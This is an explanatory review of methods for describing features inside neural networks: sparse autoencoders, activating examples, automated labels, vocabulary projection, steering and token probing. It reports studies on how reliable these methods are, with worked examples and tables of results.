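# Comparing and combining methods for explaining the features inside neural networks

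## What a feature is and what there is to explain about it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps by which the trained model gets from a prompt to a prediction. Those steps exist only as arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers represent. They usually break the model's internal state into smaller units, called features, and then describe each one in a few words, such as "mentions of tourism" or "words beginning with S".

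Researchers can describe a feature in words in several ways. They can read the text on which the feature is active, have another language model summarise that text, measure what the feature does to the output, or insert the feature into a model and prompt the model to explain the feature's meaning. The descriptions often differ, partly because the methods have flaws and partly because there is more than one thing to explain about a feature.

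### Neurons and directions

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so after any layer the residual stream is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

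Each layer contains a block of neurons, each of which is a single number computed from the residual stream. Many neurons are hard to explain, even though they seem the natural thing to explain. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such mixtures is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. This remains a hypothesis for large models. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cites work in which mixed neurons appear even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

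In the residual stream, there is even less reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0) in a three-dimensional space, and the dot product of an activation with that vector measures how strongly the activation points that way. A "feature" is a neuron or a direction in activation space that a researcher treats as one thing to explain. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions works well in many experiments but fails in others, and Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation rather than a law.

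### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody knows in advance which directions matter. The most common way to find candidates is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give its simplest form, which in slightly lighter notation is:

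Encoder: f = σ(E a + b)

Decoder: â = D f + c

Here a is the activation vector from the model, f is a list with one activation value per feature, and â is the reconstruction of a. The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The function σ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but some SAEs use a learned threshold for each feature or keep only the k largest values. Each feature has a row of E, which determines when it becomes active, and a column of D, called its decoder direction, which is the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

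In an invented example with two features, let a = (3, 4, 1), b = (0, −2) and c = 0. Feature 1 has (0.6, 0.8, 0) as both its encoder row and its decoder direction, and feature 2 has (0, 0, 1) for both. The encoder gives feature 1 the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Feature 2 gets 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), so the one active feature recovers the first two numbers of a, but the third is lost.

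Training accepts such losses on purpose. The standard objective is to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature activations. In the example this comes to 1 + 5λ. Turning feature 2 on at strength 1 would remove the error but raise the total to 6λ, so whenever λ exceeds 1 the sparser answer is the cheaper of the two. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the resulting choice: a large λ throws information away, while a small one leaves too many features active for a person to interpret. Designers also typically fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions, with no gain in sparsity.

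Real dictionaries can be far larger than the vectors they describe. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features. Barez and colleagues report that training the same SAE on the same data from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of the features, and that the frequent and semantically clear ones are the most stable. An explanation of an SAE feature therefore explains a unit in one particular dictionary. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether the model itself is in any deep sense composed of such units.

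### Logits and steering

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by its output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

Suppose that the example vector (3, 4, 1) is the final residual stream, that the row for "cute" is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and that the row for "fierce" is (0, −0.5, 1). Then "cute" gets a logit of 3.5 and "fierce" gets −1. The same multiplication works on a feature's direction alone. For feature 1 it gives 0.7 for "cute" and −0.4 for "fierce", so each extra unit of the feature pushes the first token up and the second down. This is the idea behind vocabulary projection, which lists the tokens a feature promotes or suppresses without running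 the model at all. (Real models rescale the final vector before this step, so the sums hold only approximately.)

Steering changes the feature while the model runs. In its simplest form the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + αd,

where d is the feature's direction and α is the scale, which sets how hard to push. With α = 5 and feature 1, the vector (3, 4, 1) becomes (6, 8, 1). The logit of "cute" rises to 7 and that of "fierce" falls to −3. A negative α pushes the other way. A common variant, clamping, holds the feature's activation at a chosen value whatever the input.

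The toy case makes vocabulary projection look more accurate than it may be in practice, because the change happens immediately before the output matrix. Researchers usually steer at an earlier layer, and every later layer then works on the altered vector, so the final effect can differ from the projected one. Steering can also give an incomplete explanation. Steering along one direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the same model may represent refusal as well.

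### The input side and the output side

A feature has an input side, which is what makes it active, and an output side, which is what its activity changes in the model's output. In the toy SAE, the encoder row and the decoder direction were identical, but the training objective doesn't require this. Even when they match, later layers can make a direction that tracks one concept push the output towards another.

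*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a feature that activates on "cat" and "kitten" and, when amplified, promotes "cute" and "lovely". The label "cats" would correctly predict where the feature is active, but someone who used it to steer the model would wrongly expect more mentions of cats. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that makes sense only when its inputs and outputs are considered together. It activates on passages about competition in finance and business, and it promotes the concept of war. Together these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

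In 2023, Bricken and colleagues proposed that a useful decomposition should let us interpret both when each feature is active and what its downstream effects are, and that the two interpretations should be consistent. Liu and colleagues later checked how often the two express the same concept. They sampled 250 SAE features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and kept the 215 for which both descriptions passed their tests. The two descriptions matched for 29.3% of these features, including one that activates on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". For 63.7%, the concepts were different but related, as with a feature that activates on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". For the remaining 7%, they could not establish a connection. One of these features activates on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

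The figure of 70.7% for features whose two sides are not equivalent depends on how strictly one judges equivalence. A language model helped to sort the pairs, and some of those marked "different" are closely related, such as trucks and "freight", or legal citations and "statutes". A more lenient reader would count those as matching. The tourism and "progress" cases would be harder to reclassify, and a label written from activating text alone would miss what those features do to the output.

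### Why one label may not fit

Even on the input side alone, a short label can fail for three well-documented reasons.

Polysemanticity means that one unit is active on several unrelated things, so a single label describes only part of its behaviour. SAEs reduce the problem but don't remove it. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many SAE features still activate on several distinct patterns, while Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features, gives each a single explanation. Some of those explanations are also too broad. One feature in the model Qwen3-4B had a label about English negative contractions ending in "n't". Han and colleagues measured no activation on "won't" and "don't"; the feature detects the ending of "can't".

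Feature splitting occurs when a concept that a small SAE represents with one feature, such as mathematics, is split into several features in a larger SAE, such as algebra and geometry. How specific a label should be therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with separate features for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This split does little harm if the researcher notices both features.

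Feature absorption, the hardest of the three to notice, occurs when a general feature is inactive on some inputs that fit its label because a more specific feature has taken over part of its direction. Chanin and colleagues examined a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with a fairly good F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction contained a small component of "starts with S". This component was only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so the contribution was similar. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with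 S" component from the feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. If "short" and "starts with S" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1, representing them with two separate features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them reproduces the same vector at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the right tokens and misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone who reads only the passages on which that feature fires will see only words that start with S, and no sign that any are missing.

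### Four kinds of evidence

Most of the available methods describe either the input side or the output side of a feature. Activating examples, and the automated labels that a language model writes from them, describe the input side. Vocabulary projection and steering describe the output side, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that only intervening on the running model gives causal evidence. Injection, which places the feature's direction in a prompt and relies on a model to put it into words, belongs to neither side. It is also less well supported, because Barez and colleagues conclude that models can have privileged access to their own internal states for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably.

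| Evidence | Question it answers | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | On what text is the feature active? | A large body of text and the feature's activation on each token | Effects on the output; any input absent from the text, and so everything about a dead feature, which never activates on it |
| Automated labels | What short description fits those examples? | Activating examples and a language model to write the label | Whatever the examples leave out; often a second meaning or an exception |
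| Output effects | Which tokens or behaviour does the feature promote or suppress? | For projection, the direction and the output matrix; for steering, a running model and a choice of scale | What makes the feature active; in the case of projection, also the work of later layers |
| Answers to injection | How does a model describe the direction when it stands in for a word? | The direction, a model open to intervention, a prompt and a choice of scale | When the feature is active in ordinary text; whether the answer reflects the feature's role or is only a plausible guess |

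## Reading the text that activates a feature

The most direct way to find out what a feature represents is to read the text that activates it. A researcher runs the model on a large collection of text, finds the passages where the feature is strongest and looks for something they have in common. This needs no prompt, no choice of scale and no second language model. Automated labelling starts from the same passages, so any flaw in how the researcher collects them also affects the labels.

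### From a corpus to a dashboard

The researcher first chooses a corpus, the collection of text to search. A common choice is the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers. The researcher cuts the corpus into passages of equal length, runs the model on each one and feeds the activations from one layer into the SAE, which returns a value for every feature at every token. Neuronpedia's pages for the Gemma-2-2B SAEs that Liu and colleagues studied draw on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. With roughly 16,000 features per SAE, that makes more than 75 billion values for a single layer. Nearly all are zero, and a program can discard most of the rest by keeping a running list of the passages that activate each feature most strongly.

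One pass over the corpus can collect the activating text for every feature in several layers. The scan therefore takes little compute per feature when someone wants to explain thousands of them, but a lot when they want to explain only one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the text that would explain a feature may not be publicly available, a problem that more money doesn't solve.

The researcher then ranks the passages by the feature's highest activation on any token, keeps the top few and trims each to the words around that token. Many researchers also add passages from lower activation levels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, searched 2 million tokens and kept 15 examples per feature. They took the ten with the strongest activations and drew the other five at random, favouring higher activations. Each example consisted of the activating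 token and ten tokens on either side.

The sampling rule greatly affects what the reader sees. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens: 900 at strength 1, 90 at strength 5 and 10 at strength 15. The table shows the average share of examples that would come from each strength level under four rules.

| Sampling rule | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ten strongest | 0% | 0% | 100% |
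| Give every active token the same chance | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Make the chance proportional to activation | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Take equal numbers from each level | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Sampling all activations with equal probability shows what the feature is usually doing when it is active, which may be very little. Sampling equal numbers from each activation level is best for seeing whether the meaning changes with strength. The ten strongest examples are the easiest to read, but in this case they represent one activation in a hundred.

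A dashboard puts the results on one page. On Neuronpedia, a feature's page has its top activating passages, its top logits, its activation density and a box for testing new text. Each token in a passage is usually coloured in proportion to the feature's activation on it, so the reader can see whether the feature responds to a word, the punctuation after it or a whole phrase. Density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all. The top logits come from vocabulary projection, and the page usually has an automated label too.

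One Neuronpedia page, for a feature in a layer-9 SAE with 131,072 features, is easy to read. Its ten most promoted tokens are all forms or fragments of "dashboard", with values from 2.17 down to 1.12. The most suppressed tokens reach only −0.36 and include "wine", "bite" and "EconPapers", with no obvious theme, so a reader can reasonably ignore them. The page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.1 million tokens in total. The feature's density is 0.003%, so it was active on roughly 90 of them, few enough for a reader to go through them all. A feature with a density of 1% would be active on more than 30,000, and the choice of sample would matter much more.

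### The "compile" feature

*Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature whose strong and weak examples differ, number 11866 in an SAE for Gemma 2B, another small open model from Google. Its strongest activations are all on the word "compile", but it is also weakly active on some synonyms. Kharlapenko and colleagues found this pattern in many of the features they studied.

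Someone who read only the top passages would call it a feature for the word "compile", and would be right about the cases where the feature matters most. But the synonyms suggest something broader. The feature could represent the idea of compiling, with the word itself as the closest match, or it could detect the word and respond slightly to others because the model gives them similar vectors. The examples don't show which is true. A researcher could type more sentences into the test box, some with "compiled" or "compilation", some about compiling software and some about compiling a list, and compare the activations.

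The answer also depends on the threshold above which the researcher counts the feature as active. With a high threshold the feature detects one word, and with a threshold just above zero it detects a family of words. A description such as "the word 'compile', and weakly its synonyms" covers both cases. The Neuronpedia labels available to Kharlapenko and colleagues could easily miss the weaker activations, because an older model, GPT-3.5, had written the labels from only a few of the strongest examples.

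### Why the strongest examples look cleaner

For many features, the texts that cause weak activations vary more than a set of synonyms would. Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that their features became less specific as activation fell. A list of the ten strongest examples hides this, and makes it hard to tell which of several shared properties activates the feature. If every strong example is an angry complaint about an airline, the feature could represent anger, complaints or airlines.

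In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much contrasting examples help with image models. They took SAE features from two image encoders on four datasets, with 1,000 features in each benchmark. For every feature, they chose pairs of similar images on which its activation differed sharply. They gave a vision-language model some evidence about the feature and had it pick the image with the higher activation. Random guessing would be right half the time.

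With only the top images as evidence, accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 74.7% across the eight combinations of dataset and encoder. Adding images with low activation raised accuracy in all eight, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The gains were smallest on ImageNet, which has broad categories, and larger on datasets of birds and cars, where many images share most of their visible properties. A written description alone gave lower accuracy than the top images in every case, even though the same model had written it.

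These low-activation images show what the feature does not respond to, so the experiment supports adding contrasts more directly than it supports sampling from the middle of the range. Both are easy to do with text. In the airline example, a calm passage about airlines and an angry one about a landlord would narrow down the feature's meaning better than another ten complaints would.

### How the corpus shapes the pattern

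A pattern in the text that activates a feature can come from the corpus and disappear when the researcher uses different text. The best-known demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), predates SAEs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT, an earlier Google language model that turns sentences into vectors, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels.

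Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Someone reading any one of these lists could have labeled the neuron confidently, but each list would have led to a different label.

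To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of randomly chosen directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The result for random directions is more troubling, because nobody had reason to think those directions meant anything.

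Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the four sources occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction in one source may not resemble those in another. Second, BERT places similar sentences from the same source close together, so the top sentences for a direction are often neighbours and tend to share a topic whatever the direction represents. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. The six annotators found from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

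Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers counted how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, compared with 1.7% by chance, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

These were neurons and random directions in a model that produced one vector per sentence. An SAE feature has a value at each token and is usually zero, and researchers now search more varied text, so the figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron may not apply to SAE features. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less of a concern in its own study of neurons that predict particular tokens. Its examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. The paper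 notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text.

More recently, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported a result similar to the random-direction one in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared SAEs trained on the Pythia language models with SAEs trained on versions of those models with random parameters. In many settings, common quality measures and automated explanations did not distinguish the two. A plausible reason is that even a random network gives similar vectors to similar tokens, so some of the pattern in the examples comes from the text. A set of passages that share a clear concept is therefore weak evidence that the model learned that concept in training.

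Dashboards also differ in the text they use. The "dashboard" feature's page draws on the Pile, while Neuronpedia built at least one page for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 238,145 passages of chat data, each 512 tokens long. A feature for polite requests would appear often in chat data but could be almost absent from source code. The page's configuration panel lists the corpus, and scanning different text can check how much the results depend on it.

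### Similar text on which the feature is inactive

Reading only the passages that activate a feature doesn't reveal text that fits the description but leaves the feature inactive, such as the word "short" for the "starts with S" feature. It gives an idea of precision (how many of the active cases fit the description) but not of recall (how many of the fitting cases are active). Feature absorption is one known cause of low recall.

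Tian and colleagues measured the problem directly by estimating each feature's sensitivity, the probability that it activates on text similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the 15 examples with the activating tokens marked and had it write ten similar passages. They then ran the original model on the new passages and counted how many activated the feature. The prompt didn't include the feature's label. In early trials, including it had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general.

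The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 met the conditions for inclusion. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some that looked easy to interpret did not. Among the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they were inactive on at least half of the passages written to match them. Sensitivity was 0.2 or less for 23 of them.

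A generated passage might fail to activate a feature because the language model imitated the examples poorly. To check this, human annotators compared single passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 was unrelated. The imitations were therefore good on the whole, though some were very short. In around 30% of them, five or fewer tokens preceded the token that should have activated the feature, and failures were more common in these. This may explain the result for three of the eight features in the main test that looked interpretable but had a sensitivity of zero.

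Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline also appeared in all seven types of SAE tested on a smaller scale. Larger SAEs may thus offer features that are more specific but less reliable as detectors.

These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that were inactive on more than a tenth of their examples after trimming. These conditions removed 51% of the features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. In the smaller-scale tests, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the trimming condition was applied and 0.98 after. Some of the excluded features probably need more context than 21 tokens provide, and others may be unreliable. The 6% figure applies to fairly common features that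 activate on short text, and the rate among the rest could be quite different.

### Inputs made for the purpose

A researcher can also construct an input that activates the feature instead of searching a corpus for one. The usual technique for image models is activation maximisation. A program starts from noise, then repeatedly calculates how each pixel affects the feature's activation and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Extra constraints keep the picture from looking like static. In principle, the result shows what the feature responds to without the incidental content of a photograph.

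Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict what activates a feature. Participants saw reference images for one feature of an image-recognition network, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the feature, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. With photographs as references, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they were close to chance.

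A second experiment varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91% for photographs but only to 72% for synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay participants.

The test suited photographs, because participants had to predict the response to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this by arguing that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. They also chose test images from the extremes of the activation range to make the task as easy as possible. A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), used a harder task about the effect of changing an image. People scored about 67% with synthetic images, about the same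 with every other kind of reference, and only slightly worse with none. The large advantage of natural examples may therefore be specific to the first task, but neither study found synthetic images better.

Text makes the technique harder, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make "cat" slightly more like "dog" and still have a word. One solution is to optimise the input vectors freely and then look for nearby words, but the resulting vector may be one that no text produces. Another is to search only over real tokens, which is called prompt optimisation. The program replaces one token at a time, keeps the changes that raise the activation and stops when it finds no more. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes earlier work that restricted the search to real tokens, but does not do so itself. For an SAE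 feature, the program has to use the encoder's value before ReLU, because ReLU returns zero for any inactive input and gives the search no direction.

A high-scoring prompt may be a string nobody would write. It shows that the feature can respond to that string, but it is weak evidence of how the feature responds to ordinary text, which is what most dashboard readers want to know.

### Probing with single tokens

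A simpler method tries every token in the vocabulary instead of searching. Liu and colleagues call it short-context token probing and use it in an agent that gathers evidence about a feature. The basic version places each token after the beginning-of-text marker, runs the model on the pair and records the feature's activation. A full scan of Gemma-2-2B takes 255,994 of these two-token inputs, one for each ordinary token. The agent can also put the token into a short template, such as one beginning with "The".

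One experiment compared corpus examples from Neuronpedia with a token scan as starting points for explaining the same 100 features. The agent revised its descriptions in both cases. The input score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of prompts fitting the description that activate the feature, and the share of near misses that don't.

| Starting evidence | First input score | Final input score | Fitting prompts that activate (final) | Near misses that don't (final) |
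|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus examples | 82.1 | 91.4 | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Token scan | 72.7 | 88.5 | 84.8% | 92.6% |

The token scan scored 2.9 points lower, entirely because of prompts that should have activated the feature and did not. One would expect this from evidence with almost no context, which identifies the right words but not always when they activate the feature.

Two features in layer 18 show that context can matter and that corpus examples can miss part of what activates a feature. Feature 3450 was inactive on every token in the basic scan. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". For feature 1830, the 45 available corpus examples were mostly about the word "the". The scan found 22 activating tokens that appeared in none of those examples, including "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian "nei" and "nella", which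 mean "in the".

Which method uses fewer input tokens depends on how many features the researcher wants to explain. For one feature, the initial scan and an average share of the follow-up scans used 0.59 million input tokens, 87.4% fewer than the 4.72 million in the corpus pass. For all 100 features, the total was 8.79 million, 86.2% more than the corpus pass, because the agent ran its follow-up scans separately for each feature. At the average rate, the two methods use the same number of tokens at about 50 features. But that average doesn't represent a typical feature, since only five of the 100 had any follow-up scans.

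## Having a language model write the label

A person can read a few dozen dashboards in a day, but a single SAE may have more than 100,000 features. Researchers therefore usually have a language model write the label from the activating passages. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI did this for neurons in GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active, with one token per line and its activation beside it, and asked for a short description of the pattern.

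In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published an open-source version of the procedure for SAE features, now part of the Delphi library. The group estimated the cost of labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving came from a cheaper way of scoring the labels.

### From passages to a stored label

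Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the Delphi pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Delphi runs the model on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and records when each feature is active. For each feature, it selects 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature is active. It marks the active tokens with double angle brackets and lists their activations underneath. It then sends the excerpts, with instructions and a few worked examples, to the explainer, the language model that writes the label. In most of their experiments the explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Delphi stores the last line of the reply as the label. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

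The corpus determines how many features the pipeline can label. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% of a layer's features never activated on the web sample, and another 15% activated at most 200 times. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

In an invented example, the explainer might receive these three excerpts:

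```
Example 1: our flight was <<delayed>> by three hours
Activations: ("delayed", 9)

Example 2: the 8.15 to Leeds is running <<late>> again
Activations: ("late", 8)

Example 3: she apologised for her <<late>> reply
Activations: ("late", 3)
```

A reasonable label would be "words for delay, especially in transport". Without the third excerpt, which has a much weaker activation, the explainer would probably have written "delayed flights and trains". The three excerpts don't show whether the feature is also active on "late" in "the late king" or "late summer".

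Delphi's instructions tell the explainer to write a short description of what the excerpts have in common and not to list several possible interpretations. The explainer may ignore uninformative excerpts. These instructions keep labels short, but probably make them more likely to omit a feature's second meaning.

### How much the settings matter

Paulo and colleagues varied the settings on a test set of just over 500 features. They compared the labels by detection score. A judge model, given only the label, sorts passages into active and inactive, and the score here is the share it sorts correctly. A randomly chosen label scored 0.51.

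| Setting | Median detection score |
|---|---|
| Number of excerpts | 10: 0.71; 20: 0.72; 40: 0.74; 60: 0.73 |
| Choice of excerpts | Strongest only: 0.72; random active excerpts: 0.74; equal numbers from each activation level: 0.74 |
| Explainer | Llama 8B: 0.70; Llama 70B: 0.74; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.75; a person: 0.74 |
| Activation values in the prompt | With: 0.74; without: 0.73 |
| Written reasoning before the label | With: 0.73; without: 0.74 |

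No setting changed the median score by more than 0.05. Scores varied much more between features. With 40 excerpts and the 70B model, the middle half of the features scored between 0.63 and 0.85. Adding 20 more excerpts of the same kind is therefore unlikely to fix a poor label.

Labels from the 70B model scored higher than those from the 8B model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scored barely higher than the 70B model's, and labels written by a person for 100 features scored about the same. This suggests that the excerpts, or perhaps the scoring method, limited the scores more than the explainer's ability did. However, all of these models date from 2024, and Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama, not Claude.

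In earlier experiments, EleutherAI also gave the explainer more information, including the tokens that each feature promotes. Scores did not improve significantly, and the explainer often focused on irrelevant details and wrote vaguer labels. The extra information did help with one feature in a Pythia model, which was active on unrelated function words and punctuation. The explainer found no pattern in the text, but the promoted tokens included "she", "her" and "herself", so it revised the label to mention female pronouns.

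### Strongest excerpts or a mixture

The small average difference between strong and mixed excerpts hides large differences for individual features. Paulo and colleagues give an example in each direction.

The first is a feature whose strongest excerpts are about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A label written from those excerpts described that concept and scored 0.74 on detection. Excerpts from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A label written from this wider set covered both groups and scored 0.93. It also made the feature look much more like a detector of the letters "buff".

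The second feature's strongest excerpts are about food, often leftovers, and the label written from them scored 0.89. When given mixed excerpts, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a vague description of tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

The test passages came in equal numbers from ten activation levels, which favours labels written from a similar mixture. The "buffer" label may be good enough for someone who cares only about strong activations. It makes sense to write one label from each sample and compare them, since neither rule is better for every feature and labels are easy to produce.

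### One label or several

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes sorting a polysemantic unit's passages into groups before labelling each group. PRISM takes 1,000 passages spread across the top 1% of a feature's activations. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, giving similar texts similar vectors, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into five groups. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each group from its 20 most strongly activating passages. Smaller models had produced generic labels.

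Every feature gets five labels, however many meanings it has. If it has only one meaning, the labels should be nearly the same. For one such feature, almost all five labels mentioned units of time. The average similarity of the labels is therefore a rough measure of polysemanticity.

The researchers tested each label by having a language model write passages to fit it. The table shows the probability that such a passage activated the unit more than a control passage did, so 0.5 is chance. The single labels for GPT-2 XL come from Bills and colleagues, and the other single labels come from the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

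| Units | Best of five PRISM labels | Average of the five | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column favors PRISM, because the best of five labels will usually beat a single label even if the method is no better. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65. The correct labels scored much higher, so the extra labels seem to describe real additional meanings of these neurons.

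SAE features showed no such gain. The five labels for Gemma features were also more alike than those for any other group, which may mean that these features had fewer separate meanings. Five labels per unit therefore look worthwhile for neurons, but these results give little reason to generate them for a whole SAE.

### An audit of 50 labels

Average scores don't show what is wrong with a bad label. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne published an audit of the labels Delphi produced, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer, for the first 50 features of an SAE in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They required a label to cover most of the feature's activations, take no more than two sentences, account for edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the output. They judged that 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed.

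| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow (poor sensitivity) | 7 | Feature 20: the label listed many tokens but missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed an output-side role | 7 | Feature 11: the label described input patterns, but the feature anticipates a next token related to applications |
| False | 2 | Feature 36: the label was about "short substrings", but the feature detects tokens ending in "u" |
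| Hard to read | 3 | Feature 44: the label spent 89 words listing weekday and time tokens that appear in formal announcements of events |

Some of these failures follow from how the pipeline works. Delphi doesn't give the explainer the tokens a feature promotes, so the explainer has no direct evidence of how the feature affects the model's output. The "u" feature is hard to label because language models read text as tokens and are poor at noticing patterns in individual letters, especially from a few examples. Another label wrongly attributed a feature's activation to the word "on" when the feature responded to nouns related to television.

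The 38% figure reflects demanding criteria. Only two labels were plainly false. Three were correct but badly written, and another seven lacked information that a method based on activating text was unlikely to supply. That leaves nine labels, or 18%, that misdescribed when the feature is active. The 18% figure is more relevant for someone who only wants to know when a feature is active.

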